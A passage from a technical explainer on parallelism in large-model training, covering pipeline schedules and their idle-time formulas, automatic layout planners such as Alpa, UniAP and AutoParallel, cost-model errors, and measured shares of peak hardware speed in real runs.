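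The four-server limit is part of the model because it restricts which experts a token can use. An engineer tuning a fixed training procedure could send each token more efficiently but could not add the limit to a model designed without it.

Overlap can't fully hide communication that takes longer than the available computation. DeepSeek's 1:1 ratio of computation to communication is the best case, in which perfect overlap halves the time. If DeepSeek had switched to GPUs that computed twice as fast but had the same links, the run would have been no faster, because each layer would still have taken as long as its communication. Nvidia warns that adding GPUs no longer raises throughput once computation can't hide the communication.

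A 72-GPU rack helps expert parallelism more than tensor parallelism, because the 64 GPUs that share DeepSeek-V3's experts all fit inside it. Nvidia reports that its software kept 98.5 per cent of its throughput per GPU when training DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 GPUs instead of 256. This is the vendor's own benchmark, but it fits the calculation, because racks then mainly exchange gradients, which are easier to overlap with computation. Careful scheduling can also reduce delays on slower networks. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes running exchanges within and between servers at the same time, while the experts compute. This reduced the exchanges from 30 to 5 per cent of total communication time.

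Expert parallelism also loses time when the router sends many tokens to some experts and few to others, because the layer isn't finished until the busiest device is. If that device receives 1.5 times the average number of tokens, the devices spend an average of one third of the experts' computation time waiting. The busiest device also needs extra memory, which can make a run fail unpredictably.

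Developers can even out the load by adding a term to the loss that penalises uneven routing, or by dropping tokens from overloaded experts, but both change what the model learns, so a systems engineer has to reduce the delay from the imbalance in other ways. For example, *ZipCCL* (2026) describes lossless compression software that splits each exchange into two parts. Devices that finish early can start sending the part whose size is known in advance, which uses some of the time they would otherwise spend waiting.

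### Context parallelism

Context parallelism divides long passages among devices, mainly to reduce the memory each device needs for activations. Most operations treat each token separately, so the devices can perform them without communicating. Attention requires communication because each token needs data called keys and values from all the tokens before it.

The Llama Team used 16-way context parallelism to train on passages of 131,072 tokens, so each part had 8,192. Giving each device one consecutive stretch of the passage would have made the work uneven, because later tokens attend to more earlier tokens. The team so cut each passage into twice as many chunks as there were devices and paired early chunks with late ones. With two devices and four chunks, the chunks need roughly 1, 3, 5 and 7 units of attention work. One device takes the first and last chunks and the other takes the middle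 two, so both do 8 units.

Each device then gathers all the keys and values before it computes attention. The team didn't overlap this step with computation, but it took little time because Llama keeps the keys and values small by sharing each set among 16 attention heads, and because attention work grows with the square of the passage length while the data to gather grow only in proportion to it. Balancing the work across devices is harder when a training sequence contains several documents of different lengths and tokens may attend only to their own document. *WLB-LLM* (2025) addresses the resulting differences in workload, which also arise in the other forms of parallelism.

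### Idle time in a pipeline

Pipeline parallelism needs far less communication than tensor parallelism. Each device sends its last layer's output to the next device in the forward pass and a gradient to the previous device in the backward pass, which makes two numbers per token for each unit of width. With eight layers per device, eight-way tensor parallelism needs 56 such numbers. Pipelines can therefore run over the slower links between servers.

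Their main cost is idle time. The second stage of a pipeline cannot start until the first has finished with some data, so engineers divide the batch into m micro-batches and pass them through the p stages one after another. Suppose each stage takes one unit of time for the forward and backward passes of one micro-batch. Every device then works for m units. The last stage has to wait for the first micro-batch to pass through the p − 1 stages before it, and the first stage has to wait at the end for gradients to come back. For every stage, the two waits add up to p − 1 units, so the whole step takes m + p − 1 units and

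idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 16 stages and 16 micro-batches, each device is idle for 15 of every 31 units of time, or 48 per cent. Engineers call this idle time the pipeline bubble. Published figures for it can be hard to compare, because the Llama Team and Narayanan and colleagues divide idle time by working time rather than by total time, which gives 94 per cent for the same pipeline.

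Using more micro-batches reduces the share of time GPUs sit idle, but in a fixed training procedure each one must be smaller, which makes each GPU less efficient. On a model with a billion parameters, Narayanan and colleagues found that larger micro-batches could raise a GPU's throughput by a factor of up to 1.3. The best size balances this gain against the longer idle time.

The formula also assumes that every stage takes the same time, but the final stage has extra work because it computes the model's predictions and the loss. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) reports that uneven stages raised the idle share to as much as 30 per cent in current schedules on eight GPUs.

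### Ways to schedule the work

*GPipe* (2018) introduced this way of splitting a batch. Each stage runs the forward pass for every micro-batch before starting any backward pass. The updates are the same as without a pipeline, but each stage has to store activations for all m micro-batches at once.

A schedule called one-forward-one-backward, or 1F1B, starts each micro-batch's backward pass as soon as its forward pass reaches the end of the pipeline. After an initial phase, each stage alternates between forward and backward passes, so it never stores activations for more micro-batches than there are stages. This leaves idle time unchanged but saves memory, which lets developers use more micro-batches.

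Interleaving does reduce idle time. Instead of one block of consecutive layers, each device holds v smaller chunks from different parts of the model. With four devices and 16 layers, for example, the first device might hold layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of layers 1 to 4. Each chunk takes less time, so the later devices can start sooner. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives it, the idle share becomes

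(p − 1) / (v × m + p − 1)

With eight chunks per device, 16 stages and 16 micro-batches, the devices are idle for 15/143 of the time, or about 10 per cent. But each micro-batch now goes around the devices eight times, so the pipeline sends eight times as much data. In tests by Narayanan and colleagues, interleaving raised throughput by 10 per cent or more, but the advantage shrank as the batch grew, and disappeared at large batch sizes unless they also removed duplicate messages between servers.

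Zero-bubble schedules split the backward pass into two parts, one for the gradients of a layer's inputs and one for the gradients of its weights. The previous pipeline stage needs the input gradients to start its own backward pass, but nothing needs the weight gradients until the end of the step. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) therefore computes the input gradients first and fills idle time with the weight gradients. Its ZB-H1 schedule cuts idle time to a third of 1F1B's without raising peak memory, if the forward pass and the two parts of the backward pass take equally long. ZB-H2 removes the idle time but needs nearly twice the activation memory of 1F1B and at least 2p − 1 micro-batches for p stages.

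ZB-H2 also needs a change to the optimiser step. Before an update, the stages normally exchange data to check whether the whole gradient is too large, which forces them all to wait. Qi and colleagues have each stage update first, check afterwards and reverse the update if the check fails. The training losses were bit-for-bit identical to 1F1B's, so this still counts as a fixed training procedure.

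DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends. Each device holds two stages, one for each direction, so the pipeline stores two copies of the model. While a device computes the forward pass for one micro-batch, it can exchange expert data for the backward pass of another, and vice versa. The second copy of the weights used little extra memory because each GPU held only a small share of the experts.

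The table compares the schedules for a 16-stage pipeline, again assuming that the forward pass and the two halves of the backward pass take equally long:

| Schedule | Idle share, 16 micro-batches | Idle share, 32 micro-batches | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPipe | 48% | 32% | activations for every micro-batch |
| 1F1B | 48% | 32% | activations for up to 16 micro-batches |
| interleaved 1F1B, 8 chunks | 10% | 6% | 8 times the pipeline communication, somewhat more activation memory |
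| ZB-H1 | 24% | 14% | a more complex program |
| ZB-H2 | needs at least 31 | 0% | nearly twice the activation memory of 1F1B |
| DualPipe | 23% | 13% | two copies of the weights |

By these formulas, DualPipe is idle for almost as long as ZB-H1. Most of its advantage in a model like DeepSeek-V3 comes from overlapping computation with the exchanges between experts, which the table leaves out.

Qi and colleagues tested several schedules on a 28-billion-parameter model with 32 stages, each on one A100, the GPU generation before the H100. ZB-1p and ZB-2p are versions that a program optimised for the measured times of each operation:

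| Schedule | Samples per GPU per second, 96 micro-batches | Same, 256 micro-batches | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | 0.76 | 0.88 | 43 GB |
| interleaved 1F1B | 0.82 | 0.90 | 58 GB |
| ZB-1p | 0.87 | 0.96 | 44 GB |
| ZB-2p | 0.99 | 1.00 | 74 GB |

The formula gives 1F1B an idle share of 24 per cent with 96 micro-batches, so removing all the idle time should make training 1.32 times faster. ZB-2p made it 1.30 times faster. With 256 micro-batches the idle share is only 11 per cent, and the measured speedup from ZB-2p fell to 1.14 times. ZB-2p left little idle time to remove, so further improvements to the schedule could gain almost nothing on these runs.

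### Schedules from 2025 and 2026

Long sequences make each micro-batch slower, so devices in the pipeline sit idle for longer. *BSIPipe* (2026) describes a schedule that splits sequences into pieces and runs these, instead of whole micro-batches, through the pipeline in both directions. *AMDP* (2026) mentions two other systems that pass weights between devices instead of activations, which can save bandwidth when sequences are long.

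*A Flexible Programmable Pipeline Parallelism Framework for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) presents FlexPipe, which lets engineers describe schedules in a short specialised language and automatically searches for efficient ones. *A Tabular Schedule Abstraction for Communication-Aware Evaluation of Pipeline-Parallel LLM Training* (2026) notes that a schedule with less idle time on paper can still run more slowly if the devices can't overlap its communication with computation. Memory limits can also rule out a schedule with less idle time. For example, zero-bubble schedules conflict with recomputation because devices have to keep activations until they compute the weight gradients.

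Postponing work also makes errors harder to avoid. A device normally releases the most recently saved data first, but a zero-bubble schedule may need the data in a different order. *Explicit State and Resource Contracts for Low-Precision Pipeline Parallel Training* (2026) describes a system that replayed recorded sequences of GPU operations without enforcing the right order between them. Some operations used shared data before earlier ones had finished with it, and the model's parameters gradually became wrong while the loss still looked normal. The InfraRSI Team's short loss test could miss such an error.

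Asynchronous updates would eliminate the idle time. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* (2026) estimates that ordinary schedules with 16 stages still lose substantial time at practical numbers of micro-batches, and argues that large models can tolerate gradients that are one step old. But using old gradients changes the optimiser updates, so a fixed training procedure can't benefit from this.

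### How the methods fit together in Llama 3.1

Large runs combine these methods so that the heaviest communication uses the fastest links. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the layout for the main part of training on 16,384 GPUs:

| Method | Ways split | Where the GPUs are |
|---|---|---|
| tensor parallelism | 8 | in one server |
| pipeline parallelism | 16 | across 16 servers |
| sharded data parallelism | 128 | across the cluster |

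Tensor and pipeline parallelism together spread each copy of the model over 128 GPUs. For the longest passages, the team added 16-way context parallelism and reduced the number of data-parallel groups from 128 to 8. They placed data parallelism on the slowest connections because GPUs can fetch weights in advance and send gradients while computing.

Splitting the model over 128 GPUs and carefully releasing memory also saved arithmetic, because the team could train on passages of 8,192 tokens without recomputation. To balance the pipeline, they gave the first and last stages one layer fewer than the others. The first chunk then only turned tokens into vectors, and the last only computed the prediction and the loss. This implies that a normal chunk was a single layer, so each GPU held eight chunks.

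Narayanan and colleagues compared tensor and pipeline parallelism with sharding alone (ZeRO stage 3). They trained a 175-billion-parameter model on A100s with a fixed batch of 1,536 passages and estimated how long 300 billion tokens would take. On 384 GPUs, the estimates were 84 days with tensor and pipeline parallelism and 90 with sharding alone. On 768 GPUs, they were 43 and 74 days. Doubling to 1,536 GPUs cut the first estimate to 23 days but left the second at 74, so the better layout mattered mainly at scale.

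Adding GPUs at a fixed batch size eventually reduces efficiency, even with a good layout. When the Llama Team went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, they doubled the number of model copies, so each copy received 16 passages per step instead of 32. If each micro-batch is one passage, the share of time GPUs are idle with eight chunks rises from about 6 to 10 per cent. That alone should reduce utilisation from 43 to about 41 per cent, which is what the team measured.

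Another doubling would cost much more. On 32,768 GPUs, each copy would have eight passages for 16 pipeline stages. A passage can occupy only one stage at a time, so at least half the stages would be idle at any moment, unless they had postponed weight gradients to compute. The interleaving formula gives 19 per cent here, but it assumes at least as many micro-batches as stages. Shorter pipelines wouldn't help either. With eight stages there would be twice as many copies, and each would have only four passages. For a fixed batch, the number of passages per stage depends only on the number of GPUs and the number that work on each passage together:

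m / p = passages in the batch × t / number of GPUs

For Llama on 16,384 GPUs, this is 2,048 × 8 / 16,384 = 1. To keep it at 1 on 32,768 GPUs, 16 GPUs would have to work on each passage together. On H100s, 16-way tensor parallelism would extend beyond one server, where its communication takes longer than its computation. Two-way context parallelism would add less communication but still make the GPUs wait for keys and values. Doubling the batch would keep the stages busy without either delay, but the fixed training procedure doesn't allow it.

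## How well do automatic planners choose a layout?

Choosing how to combine these methods for each model and cluster by trial and error is expensive. *AutoParallel* (Wang, Purandare and colleagues, 2026) cites a Hugging Face study that tried 3,306 layouts for Llama models on up to 512 H100s. Nearly half ran out of memory, and the tests cost about $469,000.

The choice of layout also makes a large difference to speed. In *UniAP*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) counted 64 ways to lay out a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 32 Hygon accelerators with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software. Of these, 41 failed to run. The other 23 processed between 0.22 and 2.01 passages a second, with a median of 0.82.

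A parallelism planner is a program that chooses a layout automatically. It takes a model and a description of the cluster, predicts how long a training step would take under many layouts, and returns the one with the lowest predicted time.

### What a planner searches over

A planner can choose how to split each tensor (a matrix or other array of numbers), where to cut the model into pipeline stages, and which activations to recompute. Most planners make only some of these choices.

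The familiar methods of parallelism correspond to different ways of splitting the same matrix multiplication. Suppose several devices multiply a batch of inputs X, with one row per token, by a weight matrix W to get Y:

| Method | How the devices store X | How they store W | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| data parallelism | split by token | full copies | gradients of W |
| sharded parallelism | split by token | split | W before the multiplication, then its gradients |
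| tensor parallelism, by column | full copies | split by column | nothing in the forward pass |
| tensor parallelism, by row | split by column | split by row | partial sums of Y |

A planner can pick a different row of this table for every multiplication in the model. The choices affect one another, because an operation may need its input in a different layout from the one the previous operation produced. The devices then have to exchange data to convert it, so the fastest split for one operation can slow down the next.

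### How a planner predicts time and memory

A planner makes its predictions with a cost model. For its cost model, UniAP times the forward pass of each type of layer, assumes that the backward pass takes twice as long, and measures how fast the devices communicate in different groupings. To predict how long an exchange will take, it divides the amount of data by the measured speed. It also measures how much computation slows down when it overlaps with communication. For memory, it adds up the weights, gradients, optimiser state and activations that each device would hold, and rules out any layout that exceeds the limit.

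AutoParallel's cost model relies more on calculation. It applies the roofline formula to each operation and adds a minimum time for starting the program on the GPU. It also reproduces the rules Nvidia's communication library uses to switch between methods, because switching can change the effective bandwidth by a factor of ten.

More accurate predictions take longer to compute. Janapa Reddi notes that detailed simulators of a training cluster can take minutes to hours per layout, too slow for searching thousands of layouts. His framework makes a prediction in under a second by multiplying peak speed by a single efficiency factor, which accounts for everything the framework does not model.

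### Alpa's search, step by step

*Alpa* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) was the first planner to cover data, tensor and pipeline parallelism together. At the upper level, it cuts the model into pipeline stages and gives each stage a group of devices. At the lower level, it chooses how to split each stage's work among the devices in its group.

Alpa begins by merging the model's thousands of operations into a short list of layers. It then takes every run of consecutive layers that could form a stage, combines it with every permitted group of devices, and finds the best way to split the stage's tensors. The quantity to minimise is

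cost of a stage = Σ (c + d) + Σ R

The first sum adds up, for each operation, the communication time c and the computation time d under the chosen split. The second adds up, for each pair of connected operations, the time R needed to convert the output of one into the layout that the other needs. Alpa sets d to zero because every permitted split divides the heavy operations evenly, so their computation time doesn't depend on which split is chosen.

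Alpa gives each possible split of each operation a variable that is 1 if it chooses that split and 0 if not, and exactly one variable per operation must be 1. R depends on pairs of choices, so Alpa adds another 0-or-1 variable for each pair to keep the formula linear. The task is then an integer linear programme, a standard type of problem that existing software can solve exactly. Alpa then compiles the resulting stage, estimates or measures its running time, and checks that it fits in memory.

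The upper level uses these times to choose the stages. If the stages take times t₁ to t_S and the batch has B micro-batches, a training step takes

T = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_S) + (B − 1) × t_max

where t_max is the time of the slowest stage. The first micro-batch has to pass through every stage, and each later one adds the time of the slowest. Suppose four stages take 1, 1, 2 and 1 seconds, and there are eight micro-batches. The step takes 5 + 7 × 2 = 19 seconds. If the same work were divided evenly, at 1.25 seconds per stage, it would take 13.75.

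To find the best division, Alpa fixes an upper limit on t_max and uses dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by storing and reusing the answers to smaller ones. Let F(s, k, d) be the shortest total time in which s stages on d devices can run layer k and all the layers after it, with no stage over the limit. If the first of these stages ends at layer i and uses n devices, then

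F(s, k, d) = minimum over i and n of [time of layers k to i on n devices + F(s − 1, i + 1, d − n)]

Alpa repeats this for different limits, adds (B − 1) times the limit to each result, and keeps the lowest total. It tries small limits first and stops when B times the limit exceeds the best total so far, since no higher limit could give a lower total.

Planning the layout of a 39-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs took about 40 minutes. Compiling candidate stages took 26 minutes and estimating their speed took 13 minutes, while the dynamic programming took under two seconds.

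Alpa's plan is close to the best at each level, but Zheng and colleagues do not claim that the combination is the best overall. Alpa also ignores the time it takes to send data between stages, requires the user to choose the number of micro-batches, and does not plan how to overlap communication with computation.

### Other planners

FlexFlow, an earlier planner, randomly changes part of a plan, simulates a training step, and tends to keep changes that shorten the simulated step. This method works with almost any cost model but doesn't guarantee a near-optimal plan. Automap uses a related random method. According to Lin and colleagues, both planners cover data and tensor parallelism but not pipeline parallelism.

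Galvatron uses dynamic programming within each pipeline stage to choose among named methods for whole layers. It first sets the stage boundaries and micro-batch size by simple rules, which can exclude the best plan. UniAP chooses stage boundaries and tensor splits together. The time added by placing two connected layers in the same stage depends on the product of several choices, so the problem is a mixed-integer quadratic programme, which is harder to solve than Alpa's linear one. UniAP solves it once for each combination of pipeline length and micro-batch count. Its formula for step time resembles Alpa's but includes communication between stages.

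On eight A100s without fast NVLink connections, UniAP's plan trained Llama-7B 3.8 times as fast as Galvatron's. Galvatron chose four pipeline stages with two-way tensor parallelism in each, while UniAP chose eight stages and no tensor parallelism, which needs much less communication. On eight V100s, the two planners found the same plan for three of four models.

Other planners also cover memory-saving methods. *Colossal-Auto* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that recomputation changes which splits fit in memory, but that Alpa and FlexFlow don't account for it. Its planner first searches for good splits and then for the activations to recompute, counting the communication that recomputation would repeat. Mist uses a mixed-integer linear programme to plan the layout, memory use, and the overlap of communication with computation together. The planner in *MemX* (2026) is for clusters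 with several kinds of GPU, and assigns more recomputation to devices with little memory.

nnScaler takes a different approach to the size of the search. Experts write constraints that define which plans it may consider, so they can exclude unpromising ones, but someone has to write new constraints to extend the search.

### AutoParallel

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, argue that automatic planners have not replaced hand-written layouts because many need their own software to run the model, produce plans that are hard to inspect, and work poorly with compilers and recomputation. They designed AutoParallel for production training in PyTorch. It takes a model written for one GPU, along with a device mesh, and returns an ordinary PyTorch program. The mesh is a grid of devices whose axes usually correspond to links of different speeds.

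AutoParallel chooses how to split every operation in the forward and backward passes across devices. For Llama 3 8B, the graph of these operations has 7,803 nodes. The possible splits come from PyTorch's rules, so every combination gives the same result as running on one device, apart from rounding. In a test of 1,000 training steps, switching from the expert layout to AutoParallel's changed the loss about as much as switching between two expert layouts. AutoParallel does not plan pipelines. Engineers still write expert routing and context-parallel attention by hand, and the planner treats the layouts at the edges of that code as fixed.

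The search grows quickly with the number of axes in the mesh. For Llama 3 8B, an exact integer programme has 12,900 variables with one axis, 12 million with three and 523 million with four. AutoParallel therefore solves repeated layers only once and plans each axis separately to get a starting point. It then considers only splits that differ from the starting point on at most two axes, and approximates the best combination by passing cost estimates between connected operations. With one to three axes, where the exact method could finish, the approximate method found a plan with the same predicted cost. With three axes, it took 75 seconds instead of 37 minutes.

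The team compared AutoParallel with layouts that experts had written for TorchTitan, using the same meshes and recomputation policy for both:

| Model | H100s | Expert layout, thousand tokens/s | AutoParallel, thousand tokens/s | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 54.2 | 58.4 | +7.9% |
| | 16 | 82.1 | 88.0 | +7.2% |
| | 32 | 165.3 | 181.5 | +9.8% |
| | 64 | 323.8 | 335.4 | +3.6% |
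| | 128 | 575.5 | 554.7 | −3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 design, 16B | 8 | 44.2 | 52.3 | +18.3% |
| | 32 | 153.5 | 162.6 | +5.9% |
| | 64 | 280.6 | 285.1 | +1.6% |
| | 128 | 349.8 | 373.5 | +6.8% |
| MuseGlimmer 30B | 16 | 36.0 | 36.2 | +0.5% |
| | 32 | 72.3 | 72.0 | −0.4% |
| | 64 | 142.1 | 137.3 | −3.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 128 | 199.7 | 195.1 | −2.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128 | 101.0 | 99.2 | −1.8% |

AutoParallel was faster in nine of the 14 tests, with a median difference of 2.6 per cent. Layout is only one source of the differences, because the two programs also compile the model and schedule communication differently. For MuseGlimmer, AutoParallel found the expert layout but still ran 3.4 per cent slower on 64 GPUs. Gaps of three or four per cent in either direction are therefore weak evidence about the quality of a layout.

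On Llama 3 8B, AutoParallel found a new layout. In the expert version, each GPU computes partial sums at the end of attention, and the group adds them. AutoParallel's layout rearranges the attention output so that each GPU has all the values for some of the tokens and multiplies them by the full weight matrix. In a group of eight GPUs, this sends one-eighth as much activation data. Each GPU has to gather more weights, but it can do so while computing. The 32-GPU plan that beat the expert layout by 9.8 per cent includes the same change, but the team did not test how much of the gain it caused.

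### How gains depend on the baseline

If expert layouts are already near the best available, planners should gain a lot over careless layouts and little over expert ones. The published comparisons mostly fit this expectation:

| Compared with | Planner and test | Speed relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| median working Megatron-LM layout | UniAP, Llama 7B and 13B, 32 accelerators | 2.5 and 2.0 times |
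| equal number of layers per stage | Alpa, an image model (Wide-ResNet), 32 GPUs | 1.6 times |
| sharded parallelism throughout | AutoParallel, eight models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, 8 GPUs, predicted only | 1.00 to 1.01 times |
| another planner | UniAP against Galvatron, eight tests | 0.99 to 3.8 times |
| DeepSpeed, tuned but without pipelines | Alpa, mixture-of-experts models, 16 and 32 GPUs | 3.5 and 9.7 times |
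| best Megatron-LM layout from a systematic search | Alpa, GPT models of up to 39 billion parameters | about equal, slightly faster in several tests |
| best Megatron-LM layout from a systematic search | UniAP, Llama 7B and 13B, 32 accelerators | 1.0 times |
| expert TorchTitan layouts | AutoParallel, 14 tests | 0.96 to 1.18 times |

Two rows of the table do not fit the pattern. Alpa's 9.7-fold speedup was over DeepSpeed, which specialists had built for mixture-of-experts models and whose best settings Zheng and colleagues had searched for. But DeepSpeed could not use pipeline parallelism on these models, and the servers were connected at only 25 gigabits a second, so every setting sent large amounts of data over the slow links. Megatron-LM could use pipelines, and in that comparison Alpa found nearly the same plan as the systematic search of Megatron-LM's settings. Alpa was slightly faster,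 partly because it also divided the weight update among devices, which Megatron-LM did not yet do.

The predicted gain over sharded parallelism is tiny because the eight GPUs shared one server with fast links, where the simple layout already works well. In the same comparison, the predicted time savings were much larger, at 22 to 41 per cent, for four models with under 400 million parameters. Most of the saving came from avoiding the fixed delay that comes with each of many small messages. PyTorch's compiler can also reduce that delay by combining messages.

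The size of a gain therefore depends mainly on whether the baseline's software could express a good plan and whether anyone had looked for it. None of these studies compares its planner directly with peak hardware speed, but the comparison can be calculated from AutoParallel's figures. Assuming 6 FLOP per weight per token, both the expert layout and AutoParallel trained Llama 3 70B at about 33 per cent of the peak speed of 128 H100s, or about 38 per cent if attention is also counted.

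### How cost models go wrong

A planner selects the plan with the lowest predicted time, which may not be the fastest one. Raina, Razaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop*, list several sources of error. GPUs lower their clock speed under sustained load, new software versions change the speed of individual operations, and jobs on the same network can slow one another down. The team works at AMD and tested its own tool, which measures computation on a few GPUs and calculates only the communication it can't measure. For Llama 3.1 70B on 64 AMD GPUs, the tool's average error was 6.6 per cent, compared with 28.9 per cent for Calculon, which relies on hardware specifications alone. Calculon overestimated the speed with 8-bit numbers and underestimated it with 16-bit numbers, so it predicted that 8-bit training would be 2.9 times as fast as 16-bit, when the measured ratio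 was 1.5.

An error that affects all plans equally doesn't change their ranking, so the planner still chooses the same one. The AMD tool's predictions were about 13 per cent too high for one model and 10 per cent too low for another, but it ranked all seven tested configurations of each correctly. Errors that favour some plans over others can change the ranking, and a common cause is overlap between communication and computation. AutoParallel's cost model adds the two times together as if they never overlapped, so it overestimates the step time of plans whose communication can run during computation. Wang and colleagues tested this by running 11 plans for Llama 3 8B on 32 GPUs. The plan predicted to be fastest was the fastest, at 365 milliseconds per step. But the plan predicted to come second took 495 milliseconds and came fifth, while the one predicted to come third took 422 and came second.

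The test covered only eleven plans from an enormous space, and the planner had produced ten of them by changing its own best plan. The test therefore shows that the cost model can rank similar plans fairly well, but the model could still rank a faster plan of a different kind too low.

Errors in predicted memory are easier to notice, because the run crashes. Galvatron produced a plan for the image model Swin-Huge that ran out of memory on eight V100s, while UniAP found one that worked. Raina and colleagues note that miscounting activations by only 4 bytes per element can make a plan seem to fit when it does not, because the error adds up over the 56 layers of the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8×22B. UniAP's memory estimate also leaves out fragmentation, which splits free memory into pieces too small to use. Planners can leave a safety margin, but this excludes some fast plans that would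 have fitted.

Cost models usually assume that every expert in a mixture-of-experts model receives the same number of tokens, so their predictions are less accurate when the data loads the experts unevenly. When Raina and colleagues gave the busiest device up to four times the average load, the predictions were wrong by 53 to 71 per cent at worst. Correcting for the busiest device reduced this to under 10 per cent. The uncorrected error would normally be much smaller, since the imbalance over a whole step in a trained DeepSeek-V3 model was only 5 to 12 per cent.

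### The ceiling on planning

Even with perfect predictions, a planner can return only the best plan in its search space. In Lin and colleagues' test on Llama, UniAP's plan ran at exactly the same speed as the best of Megatron-LM's 64 layouts, so a better search through those layouts would not have found a faster one. Running a planner again on the same model and cluster doesn't help either.

Even the best plan has to move data between GPUs. Wang and colleagues modelled training Llama 3 70B on 32 GPUs with different limits on how much of the weights each GPU could store. With the strictest limit, the best plan had a predicted time of 3.85 seconds, including 1.88 seconds of communication. Removing the limit reduced the total by 1.2 per cent, and communication still took 1.83 seconds. Giving every GPU a full copy of the weights would have avoided gathering them, but the GPUs would then have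 had to exchange about twice as much gradient data, and the total would have risen by 28 per cent.

The calculation doesn't account for overlap between communication and computation. If the GPUs did all their communication while computing, the step would take 1.98 seconds, about half as long. None of the plans the team considered in this test could shorten it further, because they all had the same computation time.

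Planners can find faster layouts when they search a larger set of options. When Lin and colleagues allowed UniAP only pipeline cuts or only tensor splits, it found slower plans, or none that fitted in memory. *Automatic Operator-level Parallelism Planning for Distributed Deep Learning* (2025) describes a planner that schedules individual operations and reports half as much idle time as DeepSeek's DualPipe with the same memory. For a 16-stage pipeline with 32 micro-batches, where DualPipe is idle 13 per cent of the time, that would make training about 7 per cent faster. The possible gain from each extension of the search shrinks as less idle time and avoidable communication remain.

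### Engineering time and new workloads

Planners can still be very useful when they only match an expert's layout. UniAP took about three minutes to find the best layout for Llama-7B on the Hygon cluster, while testing the Megatron-LM layouts one by one took about eight hours. AutoParallel came within 2.3 per cent of the expert layout for Qwen3 without tuning for that model. Hand-tuning makes economic sense mainly for a few flagship models that train for weeks or months, so a research team that tries many smaller designs may never have an expert layout to compare with.

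A good layout can also become a poor one when the workload changes. Wang and colleagues planned a layout for Llama 3 8B with passages of 2,048 tokens on 32 GPUs, then reused it for longer passages. A layout planned for the longer length was 1.6 per cent faster than the reused one at 4,096 tokens, 41.5 per cent faster at 8,192 and 51.3 per cent faster at 32,768. Each new plan took less than 40 seconds to make.

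## How close do real training runs come to peak hardware speed?

Even with a good layout, most large training runs use less than half of their devices' peak arithmetic speed. Llama 3.1 405B reached an MFU of 41 to 43 per cent in the main part of its training. The same design did better in benchmark tests on Nvidia's own H100 cluster, reaching about 54 per cent on up to 2,304 GPUs (Patel and Nishball, 2025, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*).

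Ordinary jobs tend to do worse. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found a mean MFU of 25 per cent across 608 training jobs that a research group inside Nvidia ran on H100s over two weeks in 2025 (*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*). *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on an open language model, gives an average of about 21 per cent over 23 days on up to 512 GPUs, with peaks of 31 per cent.

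| Published | Model | Devices | Number format | Share of peak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-3 design, 175B | 384 A100s | 16-bit | 36% (calculated from an estimated 84 days) | Narayanan and colleagues |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 H100s | 16-bit | 43% | Llama Team |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 16-bit | 41% | Llama Team |
| 2025 | GPT-3 design, benchmark | 128 H100s | 16-bit | 54% | Patel and Nishball |
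| 2025 | Llama 3 405B, benchmark | 2,304 H100s | 16-bit | 54% | Patel and Nishball |
| 2026 | Beam, 501B | 6,144 GB300s | 16-bit | 21% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 1,024 H100s | 8-bit | 19% | Nvidia, Megatron Core report |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 256 GB200s | 8-bit | 21% | Nvidia, Megatron Core report |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 256 GB300s | 8-bit (assumed) | 33% | Nvidia |

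Nvidia publishes its DeepSeek-V3 results in FLOP per second, so the last three percentages are those results divided by the chip's 8-bit peak, which is about 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for an H100 and 5,000 trillion for a GB200 or GB300. The results are Nvidia's figures for its own products. The tests in the Megatron Core report also forced the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts, which removes a delay that real runs have.

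The GB300 result is 1,648 trillion FLOP a second per GPU. Nvidia says software alone made training on this hardware 1.5 times faster in six months, so the earlier speed was about 1,100 trillion, or 22 per cent of the 8-bit peak. Nvidia also claims a roughly threefold gain over the previous generation of chips, but that comparison uses an old GB200 result of 606 trillion. The Megatron Core report gives 1,048 trillion for the GB200, which reduces the gain to about 1.6 times. Training with JAX, Google's programming library, became nearly ten times faster on the same model in six months and reached 1,025 trillion, so it must have started at about 2 per cent of the 8-bit peak.

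Software updates seem to speed up training less as a chip gets older. In Patel and Nishball's GPT-3 benchmark, new versions of Nvidia's software raised MFU from 34 to 54 per cent during 2024. By November 2024, H100s had been in mass production for well over a year, and Llama 3 8B trained only slightly faster in April 2025 than it had that November.

### Errors and distortions in MFU

Programs calculate MFU using a formula for the amount of arithmetic in the model, and the formula can be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues checked for such errors with counters built into the GPU. They estimated utilisation by multiplying the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units were busy by the ratio of the actual clock speed to its maximum. If the units are busy for 40 per cent of cycles and the clock runs at 80 per cent of its maximum, the estimate is 32 per cent. In tests on thousands of matrix multiplications,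 the estimate was within 2 percentage points of the true utilisation in at least 95 per cent of cases, after a correction for padding.

Across the 608 jobs, the counter readings and the reported MFU had almost the same mean, but they differed by about 6 points on a typical job and had a correlation of only 0.53. Two mistakes in Megatron-LM's formulas affected 82 of the jobs, and excluding those jobs raised the correlation to 0.78.

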